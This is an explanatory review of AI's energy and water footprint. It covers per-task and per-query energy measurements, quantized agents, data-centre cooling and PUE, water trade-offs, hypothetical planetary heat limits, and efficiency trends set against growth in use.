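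The 41 results are weaker evidence about agents in general than their number suggests. The comparison excludes tasks that a single call can't do because they need an action in the outside world, such as looking something up in a database. The remaining tasks are mostly questions that the models could already answer, so an agent has little to add. The agent also restarted only after an error or a timeout and never checked its answers. A coding agent that runs tests and fixes its mistakes might succeed more often.

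The study covers 11,621 goals, but many are repeats. Qwen3's runs through the 30 tool-use conversations account for 3,591 of them, and many others repeat a fixed question. The repetition makes the averages precise but adds little variety beyond the 31 task types the researchers used.

### Compressed models that need more energy

Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. This reduces memory use and usually energy per token. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, tested whether quantization still saves energy when the model works as an agent. Four of the researchers also worked on the EpSG study, so the two studies aren't independent evidence for the method.

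They compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Devstral Small 2 on 29 tasks, which ranged from database questions to repairing faulty software. Hidden automatic checks decided whether each attempt had succeeded. The 4-bit versions used 6–16% less energy per token on average. To connect this with finished work, Abkin and colleagues split the 4-bit version's energy per completed task, relative to the 8-bit version's, into three factors:

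relative energy per completed task = relative energy per token × relative tokens per completed task × relative overhead outside the model

In one task, the agent had to summarize a million sales records by customer type. The compressed 4-bit version of Qwen3 used 0.86 times as much energy per token but 1.59 times as many tokens, and its overhead from tools and waiting was 0.94 times as high. The product of these ratios is 1.29, so the compressed model used 29% more energy for the same work.

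Both versions ran the same database query and finished with the right answer in all ten attempts. In six of its ten, however, the 4-bit version first submitted an answer with a missing closing brace, which the software rejected, and had to submit again. In three others, it described its plan before each step.

The version that uses less energy per token uses more energy per completed task when its extra tokens outweigh the saving on each one. A saving of 6–16% per token offsets at most a 6–19% increase in tokens. On the tasks where the two measures gave different rankings, the version with lower energy per token typically needed 60–100% more tokens per completed task. Some of the extra tokens came from longer attempts, and others from failed attempts.

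Clear disagreements between the two measures were uncommon. The researchers ran all the tasks in three setups: Qwen3 with tight limits on tokens and steps, Qwen3 with generous limits, and Devstral. The measures disagreed on 8 to 10 tasks in each setup, but random variation alone would have produced about 5 to 9 disagreements. Only three tasks per setup showed a difference larger than the variation between runs. On those tasks, choosing the version that used less energy per token raised the energy per completed task by a median of 66%, and in the worst case multiplied it by 3.5.

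Those figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same runs to find each disagreement and to measure its size. When they found disagreements in half of the runs and measured them in the other half, the median penalty for Qwen3 fell to 31–45%. For Devstral, only two of five disagreements persisted. Averaged over all tasks, the 4-bit version used 17% more energy per completed task in one set of runs and 8% less in each of the other two.

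Better software could also remove some of the penalty. The test system counted a malformed command as a wasted step, but the researchers note that a developer could repair such commands automatically or force the model to use the right format. Measuring completed tasks is most useful in practice when an agent repeats the same few jobs many times, because a bad match between model and job then recurs every day.

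The limits set on the agent affected the results, as they did for reasoning models. Under tight limits, the two versions of Qwen3 each completed a software repair in 28 of about 90 attempts. When allowed more tokens and steps, the 4-bit version completed 45 and the 8-bit version 26. Nearly half of that difference came from one repair, which the 4-bit version completed in nine of ten attempts, while the 8-bit version kept working until it reached a limit.

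### Why the numbers don't match

The four studies didn't meter the same equipment or load it in the same way, so their watt-hours aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Requests at once | Equipment metered | Idle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | One, except in the router simulation | AI chip or graphics card | Included |
| Yang and Armour | As many as the machine could handle | AI chip or graphics card | Included |
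| Panigrahy and colleagues | One | Main processor, plus the GPU where the machine used one | Subtracted |
| Abkin and colleagues | One | Main processors and graphics card | Included |

Batch size, the number of requests a machine processes together, makes the largest difference. Yang and Armour reran seven set-ups on the eight-chip server with one request at a time. Token output per second fell by a factor of 11 but power draw fell by a factor of only 1.5, so each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average, and 18.5 times as much in one case. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found an even larger effect on data-centre chips, where a batch of 64 raised accuracy per joule 11- to 20-fold.

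Batching could widen data centres' efficiency lead over personal computers. With one question at a time, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as Apple's M4 Max. If batching helps the B200 as much as it helped the chips in the batching test, a B200 running batches would be roughly 18 to 46 times as efficient as the M4 Max running the same model. A personal computer usually has one user, so it can't fill a batch. Small models on personal computers therefore save energy mainly because they are small, and running them in a data centre might save more.

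Energy-efficiency rankings can reverse depending on which components researchers meter. Yang and Armour compared Nvidia's GB10, a chip for small desktop computers, with a workstation card. The GB10 used 39% less energy than the card when they metered only its GPU, but 3% more when they metered the whole chip package, including its memory. Panigrahy and colleagues found that metering only the AI agent's own program measured about 5% of the energy, because the model ran in a separate program on the GPU.

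Panigrahy and colleagues subtract idle power, the electricity a machine draws while doing nothing, which was 17.7 watts for the GB10. Including it would have raised the average energy per goal on that machine by 32%. It would also have made agents look better by comparison, because idle power adds proportionally more to a short single call. They also exclude the energy used to tidy up after a task, such as writing logs, which would have added 36% to a single call and 3% to an agent's work. Neither choice changed whether the agent or the single call used less energy. Subtracting idle power shows how much extra electricity a task causes, while including it is more appropriate for a machine kept running only for AI.

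The measured energy savings from compressing a model vary widely. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that each step down in precision cut energy by a factor of 3 to 3.5. On fully loaded machines, Yang and Armour found that going from 16 bits to 8 saved 27% of the energy, with almost no change in scores. Abkin and colleagues found that going from 8 bits to 4 saved 6–16% per token. The saving depends on the chip, the batch size and how efficiently the software unpacks the compressed weights, so a figure from one machine may not hold on another.

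Standard energy benchmarks hold some of these conditions constant. ML.ENERGY, the project behind Chung and colleagues' measurements, covers more than 40 models under realistic service loads. The AI Energy Score rates models by GPU energy per query on H100 chips, running one query at a time. MLPerf Power tests complete systems, from tiny devices to data-centre machines, and requires them to reach a set accuracy. These benchmarks are useful for comparing hardware or models under one set of rules, but Yang and Armour point out that none compares both scores and energy for a wide range of models on fully loaded machines.

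### Closed models and long tasks

The most capable AI systems are closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, so outside researchers can't attach a meter to the computers that run them. Yang and Armour had to leave closed models out, and the largest model they tested had 400 billion weights. Panigrahy and colleagues included one model that ran on a remote service, but they could measure only the energy used by the computer that sent the requests.

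Laboratory tasks are also short. In Abkin and colleagues' study, a median attempt lasted 15 to 31 seconds and used 2,000 to 7,000 joules. Bahi's reference figure for one job given to a coding agent is 150 watt-hours (540,000 joules), about 80 to 270 times as much.

That reference figure comes from usage logs rather than measurement. Two analysts estimated the energy use of one coding session at 41 and 600 watt-hours. Much of the uncertainty comes from the energy needed to reuse text that the agent has already processed and stored, which no provider discloses. One of the analysts assumed that reuse takes between 1% and 25% of the energy needed for new text. Bahi found no published measurements from any provider for closed frontier agents.

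The laboratory results are also an unreliable basis for estimating the energy that long tasks use on a commercial service. Long outputs raise the energy per token, which would make long tasks less efficient than the short tests suggest, but a busy service processes many requests together, which would make them more efficient. The success rate on long tasks is also unknown.

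## Measurements from working data centres: energy per query and cooling

Commercial AI services process many users' requests together, keep spare machines ready and cool a whole building, and a laboratory can't easily copy these conditions. A few operators have published the energy they use per request, and outside analysts have estimated it for others.

### What Google measured

Elsworth and colleagues metered the power supplies of the servers that run Gemini. They included every model used to answer a prompt, even the small ones that classify and route it. They divided the total energy over at least a day by the number of prompts. Of the 0.24 watt-hours for the median prompt in May 2025, the AI chips used 0.14, the servers' ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other building overhead 0.02. Google's chips-only figure of 0.10 watt-hours comes from the most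 efficient tenth of its data centres.

The 0.24 watt-hours is the average energy per prompt for one of Google's models. Google calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and reported the figure for the model that served the median prompt. Elsworth and colleagues preferred this to an overall average because a small share of prompts, those with very long text or run on underused machines, uses a disproportionate share of the energy.

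The median is a reasonable way to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts gives the wrong total. Suppose that 90 out of 100 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and the other ten use 4 each. The median is still 0.24, but the average is 0.62, so the service uses 2.6 times as much energy as you would calculate from the median. Elsworth and colleagues don't report the average.

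Google's figure also excludes training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's device, and it covers only text prompts. Mytton adds in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google never precisely defines a "prompt".

### Estimates from outside

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. He gave no method, so readers can't tell which equipment he counted.

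Epoch AI had estimated the same quantity from the computation a response takes, which is about 10¹⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip could do that in a tenth of a second at full speed, but chips serving users reach perhaps 10% of full speed, so the response occupies one chip for about a second. With its share of the server and building, that chip draws up to 1,500 watts, so the response uses at most 0.42 watt-hours. Epoch AI's published estimate was about 0.3 watt-hours.

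By July 2026, Ostrovsky's estimate for a 100-word message to a free chatbot was around 0.6 watt-hours. The estimate includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which the other figures exclude, so it isn't evidence that chatbots became less efficient. An American household would have to send nearly 500 such messages a day to raise its energy use by 1%.

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, built a more detailed estimate for large models on busy servers. All of them work for Microsoft. Their formula is, in essence,

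energy per query = server power × (tokens in the answer ÷ tokens per second) × PUE

For example, a server with eight H100 chips draws about 7.1 kilowatts when busy. If it generates 2,500 tokens a second across all its users, a 300-token answer takes 0.12 seconds of server time and uses 857 joules. A PUE of 1.2 raises that to 1,028 joules, or 0.29 watt-hours.

The researchers ran 10,000 such calculations with varying answer lengths, server power and PUE. For models with more than 200 billion weights, the median energy per query was 0.31 watt-hours, and half the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60. When they raised the median answer length from 300 tokens to 5,000, as is common with reasoning, the median energy rose to 3.91 watt-hours.

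| Source | Energy per query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | Measured; median text prompt, May 2025 |
| Altman | 0.34 Wh | Company statement without a method |
| Oviedo and colleagues, short answers | 0.31 Wh | Simulation; median |
| Oviedo and colleagues, long answers | 3.91 Wh | Simulation; median |
| Ostrovsky | 0.6 Wh | Estimate; includes a share of development |

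The agreement among the short-answer figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither Google nor OpenAI has disclosed the length of its answers or the size of its models. Comparisons with open-weight models are a better test. For Llama 3.1 405B, Oviedo and colleagues' simulation gives 0.39 watt-hours, while two independent measurements give 0.21. For the smaller Mixtral 8x22B, the simulation gives 0.06 watt-hours, while the measured figure is 0.11. An error of about a factor of two in either direction seems realistic.

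Laboratory tests that run one request at a time can greatly overstate the energy a commercial service uses per query. The AI Energy Score, which tests this way, gives about 1 watt-hour per query for Llama 3.1 70B, more than 20 times the 0.04 to 0.05 watt-hours measured on machines that handle many requests together.

Oviedo and colleagues also calculated that a billion queries a day would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours per query. This average is more than twice their median, so the median is a misleading guide to total energy use. Part of the difference is a 31% allowance for uneven demand, spare machines and networking, and the rest comes from the minority of long answers. If one query in ten is a long reasoning query, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours a day, an average draw of about 71 megawatts.

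### Reasoning, agents and video

The IEA's statement that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text comes from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). Spencer and Singh estimate that generating a high-resolution image takes perhaps ten times as much energy as a short text query, and that generating a video takes hundreds to thousands of times as much, depending on its length and resolution.

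In tests of text generation, one mid-sized open-weight model used about 0.05 watt-hours per query with reasoning off and 7.6 with reasoning on, about 150 times as much. Based on token counts, an agent that calls the model four to six times with reasoning on would use about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much as a single query with reasoning off. These figures cover only the AI chips. The tests ran one request at a time, so a busy commercial service would probably use less per query.

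Oviedo and colleagues found only a 13-fold increase for reasoning, mainly because they compared answers that differed less in length. Fortune (2025) reported about a 30-fold increase in another set of tests on identical hardware. The multiplier for reasoning depends on how short the ordinary answer was and how long the model reasons. "Thousands of times" is plausible for some video and the heaviest agent jobs, but wrong for a reasoning model answering a typical question.

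Even the simulation for long answers probably underestimates the energy agents use. Oviedo and colleagues assumed 500 tokens of input, while a coding agent may read 100,000. They also assumed that the server's speed stays constant beyond 4,000 tokens of output, although real servers slow down as their memory fills.

An agent also uses equipment that a meter on the AI chip doesn't cover. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that much of the work around the model, such as searches and database queries, runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) elsewhere in the data centre. Amazon told investors in 2026 that this work was driving "massive CPU demand".

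### What companies don't disclose

Spencer and Singh illustrate the gap in public information with a calculation. If people sent AI services 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all internet searches, and each used a generous 1 watt-hour, the total would be about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year. That is under 1% of what data centres used in 2025, and just over 2% of what AI-focused centres used.

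Most of the electricity must therefore go to something else, such as training, video, agents or AI built into business software. No company that has published an energy figure per query has also published how it expects to divide its planned capacity among these uses. Without that breakdown, we can infer almost nothing about AI's total energy use from a figure for a chatbot message, even if it is correct.

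Mytton notes in *Energy use of AI inference* that companies don't publish the same quantities. The French company Mistral reported emissions and water use for a 400-token answer over the system's whole life cycle. An energy planner would learn more from the average energy used for several kinds of task, the number of tasks of each kind, and the average number of tokens.

### From the chip to the outdoors

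Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. The equipment stores almost no energy, so the cooling system has to remove heat as fast as the equipment produces it.

In a modern AI data centre, as Ostrovsky describes, liquid coolant flows through metal plates that absorb heat from the servers. The coolant then passes its heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Fans can blow outdoor air over pipes of warm water, as in a car radiator, or some of the water can evaporate and carry the heat away. If the outdoor air is too warm for either method, the operator also runs chillers, which are large electric refrigerators that move heat from a cooler place to a hotter one.

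PUE measures how much energy all this adds. Spencer and Singh compare a PUE of 1.6, typical of older sites, with 1.2. For computing equipment that draws 100 megawatts, the calculation is:

| | PUE 1.6 | PUE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 60 MW | 20 MW |
| Whole site | 160 MW | 120 MW |

The better site uses two-thirds less energy on overhead and a quarter less in total. Google reports an average power usage effectiveness of 1.09 for its data centres, so even perfect cooling and power conversion would cut their energy use by only another 8%.

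Estimates of the industry's average PUE differ. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres* cites a global average of 1.41. Trellis reports that Google says it uses 83% less overhead energy than the industry average, which implies an industry average of about 1.5.

IIR also puts cooling at 30–55% of data centres' energy use. That can't be right for a site with the average PUE of 1.41, where all overhead, including cooling, makes up 29%. The range may describe older or badly run sites. For the same reason, IIR's suggestion that liquid cooling and other new methods could halve the sector's energy use looks far too optimistic. Oviedo and colleagues cite savings of 15–20% compared with air cooling.

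PUE can also get worse when a site cuts its power use. Suppose the servers in the 120-megawatt example use 8 of their 100 megawatts for internal fans, which count as computing equipment. Liquid cooling removes the fans but adds 2 megawatts of pumps, which count as building overhead. The site's total falls to 114 megawatts, but its PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.24.

A data centre with a low PUE may still deliver less than half of its power to the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips take about 40% of the power in AI data centres. At a PUE of 1.2, overhead would take another 17%, leaving 43% for ordinary processors, memory, networking and other computing equipment. In Google's measurements, the AI chips took a higher share, 58% of the energy per prompt, but the meters covered the whole tray that holds the chips.

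### Denser racks and warmer liquid

A rack is a cabinet of servers about the size of a large refrigerator. Before AI, a rack typically drew 10 to 20 kilowatts, according to The Information. Spencer and Singh report 13 kilowatts per rack for Nvidia's 2020 generation and 130 for its Blackwell generation, and Nvidia has announced 600-kilowatt racks in its Rubin family. Designers pack chips together because short connections lose less power and let many chips work as one computer.

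The table shows how much air or water must flow through each rack to remove its heat if the coolant warms by 10°C.

| Power per rack | Racks for 100 MW of computing | Air needed per rack | Water needed per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 kW | 7,700 | 1.1 m³ per second | 0.3 litres per second |
| 130 kW | 770 | 11 m³ per second | 3 litres per second |
| 600 kW | 170 | 50 m³ per second | 14 litres per second |

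Blowing 50 cubic metres of air a second through a cabinet of that size would take a hurricane-force wind, while 14 litres of water a second fits through an ordinary industrial pipe. Racks of this density therefore need liquid cooling. Higher density makes the heat harder to collect from the chips, but no harder to release outdoors, because the site as a whole has the same 100 megawatts to remove in every row.

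Liquid cooling can make it easier to release heat outdoors, because liquid removes heat from the servers well even when it is warm. Heat flows unaided only from a hotter place to a colder one, so an operator who needs 20°C air for the servers must run a chiller on a 35°C day. Coolant that leaves the servers at 50°C, however, can release heat into the same 35°C air with only pumps and fans.

Warm liquid also makes the heat more useful. Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI and Heat Pumps* reports that liquid systems can sometimes deliver heat at 40–80°C, warm enough for some district heating networks without a heat pump. It cites an IEA estimate that data centres could supply heat equal to about 10% of Europe's space heating needs by 2030. That figure is for potential supply, and data centres produce heat all summer, when few buildings need heating.

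Spencer and Singh note that a data centre's cooling design and local climate largely fix its PUE when it is built, so inefficient data centres will take years to disappear.

### Trading water for electricity

Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site cooled entirely by evaporation would use about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Google's data centres consumed 1.15 litres for each kilowatt-hour used by computing equipment, which suggests evaporation removes most of their heat. At that rate, the median Gemini prompt uses 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. Microsoft estimates that a typical query uses between zero and 0.067 millilitres, and it is introducing designs that use no water for cooling.

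Most of a data centre's water use happens at the power plants that supply it, many of which also evaporate water. The US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed 64 billion litres directly in 2023 and another 800 billion through their electricity, according to Briefly's *Tech companies rarely reveal exactly how much water their data centers use*. The laboratory put the data centres' electricity use that year at 176 terawatt-hours, so power generation consumed about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the electricity for a Gemini prompt would add about 1.1 millilitres, four times the published figure. A Bank of America estimate in Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* (2026) puts electricity's share of a data centre's total water footprint lower, at about 75%.

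A site that stops evaporating water may therefore only shift its water use to power plants. For 100 megawatts of computing equipment in a hot place, evaporative cooling at Google's average rate would consume about 2.8 million litres a day. Chillers that use one unit of electricity to remove five units of heat would consume no water on site but draw an extra 20 megawatts. Generating that power would take about 2.2 million litres a day at the American average, so the total saving would be only about a fifth. If warm liquid cooling lets the operator replace the chillers with fans that draw 3 megawatts, the power plants would use about 0.3 million litres a day, nearly 90% less than evaporative cooling. Solar and wind power would cut the off-site amount further, since they need very little water.

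Most companies disclose only the water they use for cooling on site, and no law requires more, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in TechCentral.ie's *AI infrastructure consumes far more water than tech companies are willing to*. Even on-site figures are incomplete. Academics writing in Truthout searched public records and company reports and found that companies don't always reveal how much water their data centres use.

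Total water use also gives a different impression from water use per prompt. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) states that the company replenished 7.7 billion gallons of water in 2025, or 78% of its freshwater consumption. It therefore consumed about 9.9 billion gallons, or 37 billion litres. That would be enough for roughly 390 billion median Gemini prompts a day, about 150 times the 2.5 billion a day that ChatGPT handled in mid-2025. The total includes Google's other services and its offices, but it confirms that the figure for a median prompt is a poor guide to a company's overall use. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached records in 2025, even as its data centres became more efficient.

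### Whether cooling limits scaling

Cooling a very large data centre is physically possible. A nuclear plant that supplies one gigawatt of electricity releases about two gigawatts of heat on site, because it turns only about a third of its heat into electricity. Engineers have built such plants for decades. A one-gigawatt data centre releases half as much heat, but at a lower temperature, so it needs more or larger cooling equipment.

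Electricity for cooling also costs little compared with the chip. At a PUE of 1.2, a sixth of the electricity goes to overhead, which includes cooling. If all of an H100's electricity over five years costs a tenth as much as the chip, that sixth costs less than 2% of the chip's price. This excludes the cost of buying and maintaining the pumps, pipes and chillers.

Cooling matters more where the grid connection is the limit. A site with a 120-megawatt connection can run 75 megawatts of computing equipment at a PUE of 1.6, or 100 megawatts at 1.2, so the better cooling system allows a third more computation. The hottest afternoon of the year matters most, because chillers use the most power then and air conditioning across the grid leaves the least to spare. An annual average PUE doesn't show this peak.

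Limited local water supply can stop a particular project. A few million litres a day that a large river could easily supply can strain a small town's wells in a drought, and evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather. Replenishing water in another river basin doesn't help those wells. Public opposition can also stop a project before water runs short. Aaron Bilyeu of the data-centre developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure told Axios that, in the court of public opinion, consuming water to cool data centres is "no longer an acceptable method".

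But developers can work around a water shortage by using more electricity or warmer coolant. Google already plans to use air cooling for new data centres in places with high water stress. Cooling therefore affects where companies build and how much of their power reaches the chips. It is unlikely to limit AI's growth separately from power, because a developer who can get enough power can usually also remove the heat.

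### Heating the planet

Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computation keeps growing exponentially, its main bottleneck "in the coming decades" will be thermodynamics and the planet's finite capacity for heat. Fossil and nuclear fuels release stored energy as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Zhu and Zhu exempt solar and wind power, which redirect energy that already reaches the Earth from the Sun.

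The physics is broadly sound, but they give neither a growth rate nor a value for the limit, so their forecast has no date. Both can be estimated roughly. Heating the Earth by one watt per square metre would take about 510 terawatts, some 29,000 times the 18 gigawatts that AI-focused data centres drew on average in 2025. That much heating is about a third of the warming effect of human activity so far, and would eventually raise the average temperature by somewhat less than 1°C. The table shows how long AI would take to reach that level, and to match the roughly 20 terawatts that humanity now uses for everything.

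| Annual growth in AI's power use | Years to 20 TW | Years to 510 TW |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, the recent growth in power for training a leading model | 10 | 15 |
| 50%, the growth of AI-focused data centres in 2025 | 17 | 25 |
| 25%, roughly the IEA's projection to 2030 | 31 | 46 |
| 10% | 74 | 108 |

The estimate of "coming decades" is therefore correct if growth continues at roughly its recent pace, but that assumption is weak. At 510 terawatts, AI would use about 25 times as much energy as all of humanity does now. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost more than $200 trillion a year, nearly twice the current output of the world economy. Growth would have to continue through every shortage of chips, power plants and money before waste heat became the main constraint. That could happen only if AI also made the economy many times larger.

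Zhu and Zhu anticipate this objection, replying that much less heat might be enough because complex ecosystems can collapse abruptly at a tipping point. Climate scientists take tipping points seriously, but Zhu and Zhu don't calculate where one lies or explain why waste heat in particular would trigger it. If the IEA's projection for 2030 is right, all the world's data centres will add about 0.0002 watts of heat per square metre, about 1/14,000 of the current human effect on the climate.

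They want AI to eliminate more waste heat elsewhere than it produces, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships. They also suggest limiting humanity's total heat output to its present level, but they don't propose to stop building AI. Their example of one joule of computing saving ten joules elsewhere is hypothetical, and they acknowledge that cheaper production tends to increase demand.

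They also consider moving data centres into orbit, where the heat would never enter the atmosphere. A vacuum carries no heat away by contact, so a satellite can cool itself only by radiation. At 27°C, a flat panel radiates about 0.9 kilowatts per square metre from both sides combined, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of panels, before allowing for heat from sunlight.

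AI could grow a long way on solar and wind power without adding much heat, which weakens the case for a heat limit on Earth. For data centres that burn gas, carbon dioxide is a more urgent problem than the heat they release directly. Over its time in the atmosphere, the carbon dioxide from a gas turbine traps far more heat than the turbine and the chips it powers release.

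## Trends over time: efficiency gains against growth in use

Whether AI's efficiency gains are keeping pace with growth in its use depends on how fast each is changing. The published rates range from 40% a year to tenfold a year because they measure different things.

| Quantity | Change per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule, leading AI chips | up 1.4-fold | since 2019 |
| Energy for a given AI task | down at least tenfold | recent years |
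| Computation to train a leading language model | up 5-fold | since 2020 |
| Cost of training a leading model | up 3.5-fold | recent years |
| Power to train a leading model | up 2.1-fold | since 2010 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | up 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Power of the largest AI data centre | up 2.3-fold | since mid-2024 |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centres | up 1.5-fold | 2025 |

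The figures for energy per task and for electricity use come from the IEA. The others come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) and the group's related analyses.

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by EPRI (the US power industry's research institute) and Epoch AI, reports that the chip figure comes from only nine widely used chips and that the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60% a year. A larger set of graphics processors from 2010 to 2023 improved by only 26% a year. Epoch AI takes chip performance from manufacturers' datasheets, so these rates assume chips run at full speed, which they rarely do in service. Newer chips fit either rate. Nvidia's B200 is about 62% more efficient than the H100 of two years earlier, or 27% a year, while Google's TPU v6 is 67% more efficient than its predecessor of just over a year earlier.

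Epoch AI estimates that the total FLOP used to train the five largest language models at each date has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. The largest training run it lists is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so the growth rate for the past year is less certain.

Epoch AI estimated how much power the chips, servers and cooling drew in training 45 models, each among the ten largest when it came out. It fitted a steady exponential trend to these estimates and found that power grew 2.1-fold a year, with a likely range of 1.9 to 2.2. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 4.8 megawatts to train, and xAI's Grok 3 took about 110 megawatts in 2025.

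The IEA's 50% rise in electricity use looks low compared with the other figures. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. If chips became 1.4 times as efficient over that year, their power use should have risen about 1.9-fold. However, the figures cover different periods, and the IEA estimates consumption from server shipments, which data centres take time to install. The IEA's satellite tracking of the most advanced AI sites shows capacity more than tripling in 18 months, or roughly doubling each year, so these sites are growing much faster than the sector as a whole.

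### Splitting the growth in training computation

A training run's computation is its power multiplied by its length and by the number of operations the hardware performs per joule. Growth rates therefore multiply as well:

growth in computation = growth in power × growth in run length × gain in efficiency

In an example from EPRI, computation grows fourfold each year, while training runs get 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient. Power must then grow 2.27-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4), which is close to the measured trend.

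The match is partly luck, because the inputs are uncertain. Among the ten largest models at each date, training runs grew about 50% longer each year, and using that rate would lower the answer to 1.9. Using the 26% rate for chip efficiency instead of 40% would raise it to 2.5.

Epoch AI also divided the growth in computation since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of a run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Power per chip has risen by only a few percent a year, so nearly all of the gain in chip speed is a gain in efficiency, and nearly all of the growth in power comes from using more chips.

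Data centres provide a check that doesn't depend on training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, which implies an efficiency gain of 43% a year, almost the same as the figure from datasheets.

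The 40% rate covers only 16-bit arithmetic, so it excludes the gains from moving to numbers with fewer bits. Over ten years, that move mattered nearly as much as better hardware. The table gives Epoch AI's ten-year factors and the yearly rate each implies.

| Source of the saving in power | Over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient hardware | 12-fold | 1.28-fold |
| Numbers with fewer bits | 8-fold | 1.23-fold |
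| Longer training runs | 4-fold | 1.15-fold |
| All three together | 384-fold | 1.81-fold |

Without these savings, power would have grown as fast as computation, at about fourfold a year. With them it grew a little over twofold.

Using fewer bits per number and training for longer contributed more than half of the yearly rate of improvement behind the 384-fold saving, and neither trend can continue for long. Chips already do four-bit arithmetic, which leaves few bits to remove. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Leading runs are on course to reach that length around 2027. If only the hardware gain of 28% a year remained and computation kept growing fourfold a year, power would have to triple each year.

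EPRI warns that the factors aren't independent. When training runs stop getting longer, a company can build a bigger cluster to compensate or let computation grow more slowly. Similarly, if chips suddenly became more efficient, a company might use the same power for a larger training run instead of using less power for the same run. The equation correctly describes past growth, but planners can't use it to predict what would happen if one of the rates changed.

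### Cheaper tasks and rising totals

Better chips account for only a small part of the tenfold yearly fall in energy per task, and better methods account for more. EPRI cites an estimate that over the past decade, training a language model to the same level took about a third as much computation each year as the year before. If the same factor applied to answering questions, it would combine with the 1.4-fold chip gain to cut energy per task about fourfold a year. The rest would have to come from running the service more efficiently, for instance by using more of each machine's capacity or sending easy questions to smaller models.

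In the best-documented example, Elsworth and colleagues reported that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mainly through software. But the median prompt isn't a fixed task. If Google moved typical questions to a smaller model, the median would fall even if the hardest questions used as much energy as before.

Falling prices also suggest that efficiency is improving. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and its estimates for particular abilities range from ninefold to 900-fold a year. These figures are only indirect evidence, because competition can lower prices without saving energy. In the laboratory comparison of small models, accuracy per watt rose much more slowly, by 5.3-fold in two years. That measure counts higher accuracy on the same questions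 as a gain, whereas the IEA's rate measures how fast the energy needed for a given kind of work is falling.

None of these rates predicts how much work people will ask AI to do. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. The IEA reports that major providers' revenue rose fivefold in a year in which their active users tripled, so revenue per user rose by about two-thirds. Some of that increase came from people paying for heavier use. Epoch AI found that the use of coding agents among OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month.

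Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could thus support about 1.8 times as much agent work. But replacing a short question with an agent job multiplies energy use by far more than 1.8.

Growth in model size also reduces the energy saved by better methods. A company can use those methods to match last year's model with less energy, or to build a larger, more capable one.

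### Whether efficiency caused the growth

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) argue in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* that AI could follow the same pattern. If so, a study that measures only the electricity used per computation would miss the main effect of cheaper computation, which is greater use. They conclude that technical efficiency alone can't be relied on to reduce environmental harm, and that business incentives and policy also matter.

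Rising efficiency alongside rising electricity use is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. The size of the rebound depends on how much electricity AI would have used if efficiency had stood still, which nobody observed. The table shows three possible values for that amount, based on the IEA's figures for 2025 and the simplifying assumption that a tenfold efficiency gain applied to all AI work. Electricity use at the start of the year is set to 1.

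| Use without the efficiency gain | Use if people had asked for no extra work because of it | Actual use | Share of the saving lost to extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 156% |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 44% |

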